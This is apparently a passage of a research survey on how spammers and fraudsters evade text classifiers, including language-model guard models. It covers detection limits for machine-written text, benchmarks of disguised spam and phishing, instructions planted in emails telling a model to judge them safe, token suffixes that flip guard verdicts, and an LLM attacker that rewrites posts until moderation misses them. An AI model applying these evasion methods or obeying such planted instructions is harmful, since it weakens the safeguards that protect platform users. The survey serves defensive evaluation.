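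Suppose a delivered message is worth $3 to a spammer, and a disguise that beats one particular filter costs $2. Against that filter alone, the spammer gains $1. Now suppose the operator switches at random between two equally likely filters, and a disguise that beats both costs $4. The spammer loses money either way, because beating one filter returns $1.50 on average for $2, and beating both returns $3 for $4. If both disguises cost half as much, the spammer can beat both filters for $2 and gains $1 again. If beating even one filter costs more than $3, a single filter is enough to deter the spammer. Randomization therefore helps in a middle range of costs, and Geary and Gouk found the same pattern in experiments with decision trees on three tabular datasets.

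Bulk spam probably falls below that range, because a spammer can spread the cost of one disguise over a million messages. A disguise that beats only one of the two filters still delivers half a million. Randomization looks more useful where each attempt is expensive, as with the loan applications Geary and Gouk have in mind.

They also found that keeping a single classifier secret could work better than randomization while people acted alone, but the advantage disappeared once those people pooled a small number of observations. Randomization kept its benefit because past decisions don't reveal the next draw, though the draw has to stay hidden until the sender has acted. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) treats the case in which people see the chosen classifier before they respond. An operator who picks a filter at random every Monday and uses it all week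 is closer to this case, because spammers can spend Monday probing it.

Frequent retraining helps if the operator changes the filter faster than the sender can complete a search. The sender in the small example, sending ten tests a day, would need up to eight days. If the operator installs a sufficiently different filter every week, much of what the sender has learned may be out of date before the sender can make money from it. This advantage mostly disappears if the sender can download each new version. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowing today's filter helps against tomorrow's. The alternating game of Dalvi and colleagues suggests that it can help if the operator retrains only on the latest mail, because the new filter may no longer catch old disguises. Keeping old examples in the training data ought to help the operator, though they didn't test this.

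### A limit on detecting machine-written text

Some operators want to catch scams by recognizing text that a language model wrote. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit on how well any detector can recognize such text.

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains TV as one minus the overlap between the two. A human writes each possible text with some probability, and so does the machine. Adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for every text gives the overlap. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

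Sadasivan and colleagues measure a detector by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots its detection rate against its false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written text higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

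TV is also the largest possible gap between the probabilities that the two sources produce a text from any given set. The texts that a detector flags form such a set, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. The best curve this allows starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1 and stays there. The area under that curve gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

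If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches at most 21% of machine texts.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

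Extra computing power doesn't raise these limits. A better detector can get closer to them, but no detector can tell which source produced a text that is equally likely to have come from either. That counts against the idea that defenders' hardware will determine who wins, at least for single messages.

The bound is a theorem, but nobody knows the true total variation distance (TV) between human text and the output of current models. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it falls as models improve. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found that larger versions were closer to human text. To make the calculation possible, they sorted all tokens into five groups, which discards most of the differences between texts. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, rewriting can make the distance very small.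 A sender might also train a text generator against a particular detector.

Schnell adds that human writing has no single distribution to compare with, so a detector can separate one group's writing from machine text and fail badly on another's. He cites a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. A mail provider with users worldwide would have the same problem.

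### Many messages from one sender

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can often examine more than one text from the same source, such as a social media account that may have hundreds of posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between human-written and AI-generated collections approaches 1 as posts accumulate, even when single posts are hard to tell apart. The number of posts needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single posts, so halving TV requires about four times as many posts.

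For example, suppose TV = 0.2, and 60% of machine messages and 40% of human ones have some property. Flagging every message with the property would be useless, because it would wrongly flag 40% of human messages. But suppose an operator checks 100 independent messages from each account and flags the account if at least 50 have the property. This catches about 98% of machine accounts and wrongly flags just under 3% of human ones. With 400 messages and a cutoff of 200, both error rates fall below one in 10,000.

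Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar effect with real text. When they gave a simple classifier two samples from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. The two results don't conflict, since one is a limit on what a detector can learn from a single observation and the other describes how quickly detection improves with more.

The dispute is over whether operators can get enough independent samples. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that sentences in a document are often correlated and that many samples may not be available. Chakraborty and colleagues had already shown that more samples are needed when they are correlated. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that Chakraborty and colleagues' result also assumes that the detector knows both distributions. If half of the machine's output is human-like, a detector needs about four times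 as much text for the same guarantee, according to a bound in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025).

Bulk senders therefore face a tradeoff. If they send a million identical copies, the operator gets only one independent sample but can catch them by matching the copies. Having a model write every message differently makes matching harder, but it gives the operator up to a million samples to analyze. Senders can respond by spreading the messages over thousands of accounts, so that no account sends enough to be detected on its own. The operator then has to work out which accounts belong together. A fraudster who writes a single careful message to one company's accountant doesn't face this tradeoff.

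Even with enough samples to prove that a machine wrote a message, a detector has only weak evidence that the message is a scam, because many honest businesses now write their mail with language models.

### Accounts, links and payments

The simulated spammers in these experiments could change only the words of their messages. A real mail provider also knows how old an account is and where its links lead, and a bank knows which account would receive a payment. The game of Dalvi and colleagues could treat these facts as features that are hard to change. If the filter in the small example added 2 points for an account less than a month old, the scam would score 8.5. The three edits in that example would lower the score to 4.7 but lose about 5% of the replies instead of 2%. The sender might do better to buy an older account, and having the filter's weights wouldn't lower its price.

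Sadasivan and colleagues' bound holds for any two sources of text, including scams and legitimate mail. Most scams have to differ from ordinary mail somewhere, because they have to ask for something. But a fraudulent invoice can copy a real supplier's invoice word for word and change only the account number. A filter that reads the text then has almost no evidence of the fraud, while the bank can see that its customer has never paid that account.

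## Tests with fixed sets of disguised messages

Static tests use a fixed set of disguised messages to measure how often existing disguises work on the classifiers that operators run, which mathematical models don't establish. Operators need to know this because spammers reuse what has worked before. An operator can also rerun the same messages after every update to check that an old weakness hasn't come back.

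### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Young took 1,300 of his 1,445 prompts from public collections, about 800 of them harmful and 500 harmless. He added 145 new prompts, all but 10 of them labeled harmful. Most of these present a harmful request as routine work, such as academic research or a company's security check. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B did best overall, classifying 85.3% of all prompts correctly, but it got only 33.8% of the new ones right. Young reports the change for nine of his ten models, and all nine did worse on the new prompts.

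The two sets are hard to compare directly, because 38% of the public prompts are harmless but only 7% of the new ones are. A model that never flagged anything would therefore score 31 points lower on the new set. A fairer comparison is the share of harmful prompts each model caught in each set, which can be roughly estimated from Young's overall figures by assuming that the model treated harmless prompts the same way in both.

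| Guard model | Right on public prompts | Right on new prompts | Drop (points) | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84% | 38% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
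| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 48% |

By this estimate, most of Llama Guard 3 8B's drop disappears, since it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. The drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger IBM model remain. The smaller IBM model, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, had the smallest drop, and Young considers it the best at handling new attacks. But it also flagged about a third of the harmless prompts, too many for any platform to accept.

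Young suspects benchmark contamination, meaning that some of the test prompts, or close copies of them, were in the models' training data. Makers of guard models need many harmful prompts, and public collections are an obvious source. Five hundred of Young's public prompts come from a collection of real attempts to get around chatbots' rules in 2022 and 2023, which anyone training a guard model in 2025 could easily have used. A model may then flag a prompt because it resembles one it was trained on, so the test measures memory as well as judgment. Suppose 700 of 1,000 test prompts were in the training data, and a model catches 98% of those and 45% of the rest. It would score 82% on the test but catch only 45% of harmful prompts on a platform where attackers write their own.

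Contamination is hard for outsiders to prove because developers who publish a model's weights often withhold its training data. Young accepts that the new prompts may simply differ in kind from the public ones. He also points out that their author may have favored styles expected to succeed, and that with only 145 prompts the margin of error is about 8 points. Some of the labels are debatable too. One new prompt, a customer's plea for a refund after the deadline, hardly fits any category Meta lists for Llama Guard. A cleaner test would compare old and new prompts of the same kind. Whatever the cause, a model's high score on public prompts was a poor predictor of how it would do on Young's new ones.

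In two model families the smaller model did better overall. Llama Guard 3 1B was right on 59.9% of all prompts and the 8B version on 48.4%. Young suggests that larger models may memorize more of their training data. A simpler explanation for Llama Guard is that the 1B model flags far more prompts of all kinds, including 36% of the harmless ones, against under 3% for the 8B model. That doesn't explain the ShieldGemma results, where the 2B model caught 45% of the harmful prompts and the 9B model 32%, while both wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. These results are at default settings, so they don't show that extra size is useless, but operators shouldn't assume that the largest model is the safest.

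Young also found that two models sometimes answered a prompt instead of judging it. NVIDIA's model did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's smaller model in 11.1%. An operator can still get a score in such cases by reading the probability of the verdict word, as Llama Guard's makers intended, so the problem depends partly on how the operator runs the model.

He could run these tests because the ten models are open. He left out commercial moderation services, whose terms restrict adversarial testing. The results are a modest argument for releasing models openly, since outsiders found weaknesses that didn't show up in the makers' own benchmark scores. But those weaknesses still have to be fixed, and the study doesn't include a repaired model.

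### Text messages with altered characters

Language models do much better against crude disguises. *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025) tested six models on 10,000 text messages, half of them spam. The researchers then altered common spam words in 300 of the spam messages, using nine methods. Six of the alterations are visible, mostly changes to a single character, and three are nearly or completely invisible to a reader. Links and phone numbers stayed intact, so the messages would still have worked as spam. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the open models on about 57,000 other messages and repeated the test.

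| Model | Legitimate messages flagged | Unaltered spam caught | Spam caught under the worst alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek | 0.8% | 89.3% | 81.6% |
| Mixtral | 16.8% | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 47.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.6% | 96.9% | 94.9% |
| Mixtral, fine-tuned | 1.0% | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 1.5% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
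| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 0.04% | 97.2% | 96.9% |

Only DeepSeek did much worse on the altered messages, and the invisible changes hurt it most. Several models caught more spam after the alterations than before, perhaps because odd spelling is a sign of spam. Older, conventional filters did far worse in earlier work that Salman and Basta cite, losing more than 40 points of accuracy under the same kinds of change.

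However, the altered set contained only spam, so any model that flags too much looks better than it is. Llama 2 70B appears robust in this test, but without fine-tuning it flagged more than half of all legitimate messages. Fine-tuning helped mainly by removing this problem. The fine-tuned Mixtral caught about as much altered spam as before but wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate messages instead of 17%.

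Before any alteration, GPT-4 caught 98.7% of the 300 messages, but only 85.7% of the 5,000 spam messages from which the researchers had drawn them at random. For Llama 2 13B, the figures are 94.9% and 52.4%. Random sampling can't explain gaps that large. The comparison between altered and unaltered messages may still hold, but it would be unwise to treat the rates as estimates of what these models would catch in use.

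### Added text and the effect of fine-tuning

Tang and Li (2025) reached a much more pessimistic result in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and BERT, two small language models from before 2020, on two public email collections. The filters missed 1% to 3% of unaltered spam. Tang and Li then used a separate, simpler filter to find words typical of legitimate mail, and added those words to the spam, either as a list or in sentences.

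Both filters missed every spam message in both collections when the added text came first. They missed between 33% and 52% when it came after the first sentence, and between 2% and 10% when it came at the end. Tang and Li attribute this pattern to the way language models use early context to interpret what follows, but the filters' length limit probably explains most of it. The filters read only the first 32 tokens of a message, about two dozen ordinary words, so text added at the front pushed most or all of the spam past that limit. An operator could fix this by having the filter read the whole message, which would take more computing but no new technique.

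Salman and Basta conclude that fine-tuning makes a filter harder to fool, which seems to conflict with Tang and Li's results. Tang and Li found that a second round of training reduced their filters' ordinary errors but sometimes raised the share of disguised spam that got through. On one collection, the share of spam with an added sentence that GPT-2 missed rose from 44% after the first round to 50% after the second.

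The two studies' designs differ too much to settle the question. Salman and Basta used far larger models, trained them on a decade of messages from several sources, and made small changes to words already in the spam. Tang and Li used small models, trained each on a single collection, and added new text that counts as evidence of legitimate mail. They couldn't compare their models with versions that hadn't been fine-tuned, because GPT-2 and BERT can't do the task without fine-tuning. A direct test would try both kinds of disguise on one model before and after fine-tuning, at the same false-positive rate. For now, the safest reading is that fine-tuning a large model on varied data makes it more accurate without making it more vulnerable to misspellings. Neither study shows how well a large fine-tuned model handles added text.

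### Training data from the wrong place or time

In a second experiment, Tang and Li trained a filter on one collection and tested it on another, to see how well it works on mail unlike its training data. They describe this as data poisoning, but nobody tampered with the training data, which is what the term normally means. An attacker might do that by getting spam into the data with the label "legitimate".

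A spam filter that makes almost no mistakes on messages from the collection it was trained on can be useless on messages from another. BERT trained on business email caught all the spam in a set of text messages but also flagged 80% of the legitimate ones. GPT-2 trained on text messages missed 49% of email spam and flagged 43% of legitimate email.

Spam also changes over time, which researchers call concept drift. Salman and Basta trained five conventional filters on a well-known collection of text messages released more than a decade ago. The filters caught between 95% and nearly 100% of spam in held-out messages from that collection, but only 7% to 29% of spam that people reported between 2020 and 2023. None of the newer spam was written in response to these filters, so ordinary change reduced detection more than most of the deliberate disguises in the same study did.

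Mixtral, fine-tuned on the same older collection, caught 81% of the newer spam and wrongly flagged 0.3% of legitimate messages. When the researchers added five recent spam messages to its instructions as examples, it caught 93% and wrongly flagged 0.5%. This helps defenders, because a model already trained on a lot of ordinary language needs only a handful of examples to adapt to new spam, and an operator can add those in minutes without retraining. Some of Mixtral's lead may come from its general training on internet text, which could have included some of the newer scams or even the test messages.

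### Phishing emails reworded by a language model

A fluent rewording may leave none of the traces that spelling tricks do. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tested three then-current closed models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, on 2,000 emails, half of them phishing. The models classified 95%, 94% and 88% of the emails correctly, respectively. The researchers then picked 200 phishing emails that all three had caught and had GPT-4o reword each one once, keeping the meaning and the original requests. Removing refusals and damaged texts left 189.

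GPT-4o missed 8 of the reworded emails (4.2%), Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 (12.7%) and Grok-3 missed none. The models had caught nearly all of the originals, so the rewording must account for almost all of these misses. But the selection left out emails that were already hard to recognize, which a little rewording would be most likely to get past the models. Grok-3's perfect result is less impressive because it flagged 24% of the legitimate emails in a separate English set.

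These rates are for one rewording per email. If every rewording had the same, independent chance of passing, trying ten per email would get 35% of the emails past GPT-4o and 74% past Claude Sonnet 4. The tries wouldn't be independent, because some emails make requests too blatant for any wording to hide, so rewording without feedback would presumably get fewer through. A sender who learns from each verdict could get more through, but a test with a fixed set of emails can't measure that.

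Hasan and colleagues also tested emails containing an instruction to the model to call the email safe. Older filters don't have this weakness because they don't follow instructions. When one such instruction was added to 1,000 phishing emails, Grok-3 missed 12.3%, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 1.3%. Some of these emails would have passed anyway, so the instruction accounts for only part of each figure. In a second test, the researchers added six different instructions to the 189 reworded emails. GPT-4o then missed 1.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 2.9%, less than without the instructions. The instructions apparently made the emails easier to recognize as phishing. The paper's conclusion mentions attack success rates of 10% to 40%, but the highest rate in its results is 12.7%.

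Translation made the models wrongly flag more legitimate emails. The researchers translated 179 emails, 170 of them legitimate, into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The share of legitimate emails flagged rose from 2.4% in English to an average of 24.1% in the other three languages for Claude Sonnet 4, from 10.0% to 13.7% for GPT-4o, and from 24.1% to 43.3% for Grok-3. A bank with customers in Dhaka therefore couldn't rely on a threshold that works in English. The test had only nine phishing emails per language, too few to show whether translation helps phishing get through.

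A defender can also train a filter on machine-written phishing. Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, collected real emails and had commercial language models write more than 41,000 phishing emails and about 6,000 legitimate ones. In a simple comparison of vocabulary, the machine-written phishing resembled legitimate mail more than the older phishing did. They trained a medium-sized language model on a mixture of the collected and machine-written emails, then trained a much smaller model, with 4.5 million parameters, to imitate it. On mixed traffic, the small filter's weighted F1 score was within 1 to 2.5 points of those of much larger models, and it ran 80% to 95% faster. If that result holds, a mail provider doesn't need a large model to detect fluent phishing.

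However, the way they built the test set makes the task easier. A language model scored each generated email for familiar signs of phishing, such as urgency or a suspicious link, and the researchers used the scores to discard weak examples. A careful fraudster would want to write phishing without those signs. The same services supplied both training and test material, so the results don't show how the filter would do on text from a model it wasn't trained on. To guard against inflated results, Eskandarian and colleagues removed about 10,000 near-duplicates from a pool of 25,000 emails, which makes it less likely that the filter was tested on emails almost identical to ones in its training data.

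None of these studies covers scams that develop over a long conversation, or fraud that shows up in payment records. A romance scam can start with weeks of harmless messages, and a filter that scores each message separately would have nothing to flag until the request for money.

### Cleaning the text before classifying it

Operators can easily undo some disguises before a message reaches the classifier by deleting invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters with ordinary ones and correcting misspellings. This is called text normalization. The invisible changes that fooled DeepSeek would be the easiest to remove, but operators would need to be careful because some writing systems, including Persian and several Indian scripts, use invisible characters legitimately.

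Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, measured how much normalization helps conventional filters, rather than language models. One version of the filters received text after basic cleaning, such as the removal of numbers and special characters. The other received text that also had its spelling corrected and its run-together words split. Four attack programs with full access to a filter then altered characters in phishing emails it had caught, until the filter let them through or the program stopped. The researchers then cleaned the emails that had got through and ran them through the filter again.

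Adding spelling correction and word splitting to the basic cleaning greatly helped a small neural network, one of the best filters tested, against two of the four programs. The number of emails that got past the filter fell from 260 of 460 to 46 of 435 for one program, and from 215 of 460 to 42 of 435 for the other. The extra cleaning made no difference against a third program, which got about 35% of emails through either way. That program had altered more than half of the words, which may be more than a spelling corrector can repair, but it must also have made many of the emails look odd to the people they were meant to fool. The fourth program rarely got emails past the filter with either level of cleaning.

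On later emails that nobody had altered, the extra cleaning raised the share of phishing that this filter caught from 90% to 93%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from about 3.6% to 5.5%. This is presumably because correcting unusual names and abbreviations removes some of what distinguishes one email from another. A platform would have to decide whether protection from misspelled phishing is worth about 50% more false alarms.

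Normalization does little against rewording, because a reworded email has no misspellings to correct. Even for misspellings, Kulal and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about the cleaning. The attack programs worked against the filter alone, so their emails were a fixed set for the version with cleaning. Anyone can download the spelling corrector and the word splitter for free. An attacker with copies of them and of the filter could run each disguised email through all three and send only the 46 that still get through.

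## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the classifier's answers

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an attacker gains by revising a blocked post after each verdict, which static tests can't show. The researchers work at Alibaba, which runs some of China's largest shopping platforms, and they used real posts that had already got past moderation.

### Twelve rounds of rewriting

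The test starts with 5,002 posts from shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each had escaped the platform's moderation until a user reported it. A language model selected posts that seemed deliberately disguised. Professional moderators then wrote down what each post really meant. Two people labeled each post independently, and a third checked their work. The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: advertising that lures users off the platform, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam.

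Jian and colleagues sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar content and similar disguises. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model, played the attacker. In each of twelve rounds, it rewrote every post in a cluster using one strategy and submitted the results to the classifier, which returned a verdict and a short reason. The same DeepSeek model then graded each rewrite from 1 to 5 on how well it preserved the original's harmful meaning. It used the verdicts, reasons and grades to propose a new strategy, which replaced the old one only if it did better on the same posts.

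A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the classifier and received a grade of at least 3. The attacker could query the classifiers but never saw their weights.

The researchers ran the attack on thirteen classifiers. Seven were leading general-purpose models, each given a written policy. The other six came from three small open-weight models, each tested with and without fine-tuning.

| Classifier | Missed as submitted | Missed after twelve rounds, still readable |
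|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The figures in the first column are high because every post had already fooled a platform, so readers can infer little from them about how these models handle ordinary harmful posts. The 42-point increase is more informative because the posts, models and policies were the same before and after.

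Static tests can be misleading for some clusters. The seven models caught every post in one cluster of gambling promotions as originally submitted, but missed an average of 85.7% after the attacker adapted them. In a cluster of posts that steered users to other social media accounts, the average miss rate rose from zero to 94.2%. Both were among the ten most vulnerable clusters, but the attacks' average success rate was above 80% in 139 of the 229 clusters.

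Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with a success rate of 62.5%, compared with 89.8% for gambling and fraud and 91.7% for pornography. An insult has to be recognizable to its target, which presumably leaves less room for disguise. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well overall, but GPT-5.5 missed 97.7% of adapted gambling and fraud posts, while Gemini missed 71.2%. A bank that compared only their overall scores would miss this difference.

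Success rates rose quickly in the early rounds and then leveled off. An average cluster has about 22 posts, so twelve rounds take roughly 260 submissions. If each submission carried a 2% risk of losing an account, as assumed in the earlier example of a spammer testing edits, the attacker would lose about five accounts per cluster, or fewer if they stopped early.

### Small models and private fine-tuning

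The small models did worse: the attack succeeded against them 91.2% of the time on average. Fine-tuning hardly changed this. Jian and colleagues trained each model on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful, in the same five categories. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B but rose from 91.2% to 91.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. When the researchers repeated the attack on 20 clusters, results for the original small models varied by about one percentage point. Qwen3-4B's 3.1-point improvement may therefore be real, but it is too small to help a platform much.

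This result is discouraging for operators who rely on private fine-tuning, since the attacker needed neither the original weights nor the fine-tuned ones. However, the training posts didn't include the attack's rewrites, so the experiment doesn't test adversarial training, which [What each side gains from open weights and more computing power] covers. Jian and colleagues also don't report how well the small models did on the posts as submitted. Fine-tuning may have made them better at catching posts by people who don't adapt.

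### How far to trust the 80% figure

The same model wrote the disguised rewrites and graded whether their meaning survived, so the researchers had people check a sample of 438 that had got past a classifier. Of the 272 that the model graded as readable, people agreed that 228 (83.8%) still conveyed the harmful meaning. Of the 166 it graded as unreadable, people found the harmful meaning in 128. The model therefore identified only 64% of the rewrites in which people found the harmful meaning.

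Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rates are a conservative lower bound. That doesn't quite follow, because 16% of the posts counted as successes in the sample were not. If the same error rates hold for the seven leading models, about 67% of all posts were correctly counted as getting through in readable form. Up to another 15% of all posts may have got through but not been counted, depending on how many of the uncounted posts passed the classifier. The true rate would then be between 67% and 83%, still far above the 38% missed as submitted.

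The standard for "readable" was also fairly generous. The grading model had access to the original post, unlike the intended reader of a scam. For advertising, a grade of 3 covers posts whose contact details a person can recover only with considerable reasoning. Regular customers of an illegal betting site might make that effort, but a stranger targeted by an investment scam might scroll past. The rates are therefore probably more realistic for trade between people who know what they are looking for than for fraud against strangers.

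The attacker also received more information than most platforms give. A blocked user might learn which rule a post broke, but would rarely be told which details led the classifier to block it. The researchers didn't test the attack with verdicts alone, so it isn't clear how much the explanations helped. An operator can easily withhold explanations, but honest users would then have a harder time learning why their posts were removed.

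The test included no harmless posts, so it didn't measure false-positive rates. Without those rates, the ranking of models is unreliable, and we can't tell how many harmless posts stricter settings would flag. Under every policy, the leading models had instructions to let a post through when the evidence was weak. The same instructions applied to the original posts, so they can't explain the increase, but they meant the attacker only had to weaken the evidence.

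Every post was in Chinese. The researchers chose Chinese platforms partly because disguised writing is especially varied there. They expect the same problem in other languages, which seems right, but the size of the effect in English hasn't been measured. They also scored each strategy on the posts used to develop it, so they don't know how well it would work on new posts of the same kind.

### What changes when the attacker uses another model

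Jian and colleagues repeated the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other models as the attacker. The original attacker, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, had succeeded with 73.0% of the posts. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, succeeded with 39.9%, and GPT-5.5, a closed model, with 12.3%.

Gemini missed 37.1% of the posts when nobody rewrote them, so rewriting them with Qwen3-32B gained the attacker less than 3 points. A spammer using GPT-5.5 would have done much better sending the originals. Some of the difference between models may come from the grading, since each model judged its own rewrites and some may have been stricter than others. But a 33-point gap between two open-weight models is large enough to suggest that the attacker's skill matters a great deal.

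GPT-5.5 did badly mainly because it refused, returned a warning or wrote a harmless version for 79.5% of the posts. When it did comply, about 60% of its attempts succeeded. That rate might be lower on the other posts, because GPT-5.5 may have complied mostly on milder ones. Still, the result suggests that GPT-5.5's refusals protected Gemini more than any lack of ability on GPT-5.5's part.

This is fairly direct evidence that open-weight models help attackers as writing tools. A closed model's refusals hindered the work, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a capable model that anyone can download, did not refuse. The researchers chose it because it was less cautious than the leading models, so they didn't have to remove its safeguards first. A closed model with equally few refusals would also have worked, at least until its operator noticed.

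The comparison gives less support to withholding the next open model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is already public, so this attack will remain possible whatever other developers do. A new release could provide a better rewriter, and the gap between Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp suggests that such improvements can matter. But success rates against leading classifiers are already 73% to 89%, so they don't have much room to rise.

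### Rewrites sent to a different classifier

Rewrites made to get past one classifier often get past others too, which makes the attack much harder to stop. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites made for each of three closed models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and submitted them unchanged to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% got through in readable form.

The researchers note that this is 66% to 73% of the success rate on the original target. This ratio overstates how well the disguises transfer, because many of the posts would have passed without any rewriting. The three models missed 32% to 37% of the unaltered posts, so disguises developed on another model added roughly 14 to 21 percentage points. Disguises developed on the target itself added 36 to 41 points. By this rough estimate, an attacker who practices on a different model gets a bit less than half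 the benefit.

Keeping its classifier secret therefore gives a platform some protection, but not much. The attacker could do all the practicing out of the platform's sight. However, all three classifiers were closed, so the check doesn't show how well an open-weight model would serve as the surrogate. [Attacks prepared on one model and tried on another] covers experiments that do.

### Attacks that use the guard model's weights

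An attacker who has the classifier's weights doesn't have to learn from its answers. Bassani and Sanchez tested this kind of attack on 15 open-weight models, of which 13 were guard models and two were versions of a general model from Mistral. They used each model's weights to search for a few tokens that would make it judge an unsafe chatbot prompt safe. They added these tokens to the prompt without changing the original request.

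| Model | Missed, unaltered | One added token | Two added tokens | Four added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 54% | 95% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% | 8% | 40% | 93% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 13% | 56% | 98% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Average of all 15 | 7% | 45% | 78% | 96% |

For comparison, Bassani and Sanchez also reworded the same 100 prompts by hand in vaguer language, which requires no access to the model. The 15 models missed an average of 30% of these, and Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded guard model, missed 32%. Access to the weights let an attacker raise that rate to 95% by adding two tokens, which the attacker could find without sending the operator any messages. This advantage is much larger than we would expect if releasing the weights favored defenders.

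IBM's Granite Guardian models resisted one added token better than most. According to Bassani and Sanchez, IBM had trained them on examples of this type of attack, but four added tokens still defeated them almost every time. Some of their resistance may also come from a general tendency to flag unusual text. When the researchers put typing errors into 100 harmless prompts, the false-positive rate of IBM's four models rose from between 1% and 3% to between 7% and 62%, depending on the model and the kind of error. Rates like these would make a classifier unusable on a platform whose users type quickly on their phones. The other models' rates stayed at 3% or less.

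These results come from 100 English prompts, all so blatant that most of the models caught nearly all of them before they were altered. Subtler prompts would presumably be easier to disguise. The guard models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how current versions would do.

Even with the weights, an attacker may lack the platform's own policy and instructions. *SelfGrader* (2026), which introduces a detector for attempts to get around a chatbot's rules, offers some evidence that this matters. The researchers searched for text that would push each of three detectors, including Llama Guard, toward a "safe" verdict, then added it to prompts already designed to get around safeguards. The added text barely increased the number of prompts that passed Llama Guard, and none passed the new detector. The researchers suggest that the long instructions surrounding a user's text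 in practice may have weakened the effect. However, their search made random changes guided by the detector's output, a less informed method than calculating changes from the weights. An attacker who used the weights and knew the full instructions might have done considerably better. The result gives operators a reason to write their own policy and keep it private, but it doesn't show that a downloaded guard model is safe.

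### A repaired guard model

*Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries to repair Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 8B, after first tracing how disguised text misleads them. The disguise changes the model's internal representation from the start, but the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" look normal until the last five of the 32 layers, where the verdict flips. Disguised text also makes the model spread its attention over many words instead of concentrating on the most informative ones.

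The repair leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable parts. One part near the input learns to undo the initial change, and others placed at intervals through the model redirect its attention. The added parts increase the number of parameters by less than 0.1% and the running time by about 2%, so even a small operator could use them.

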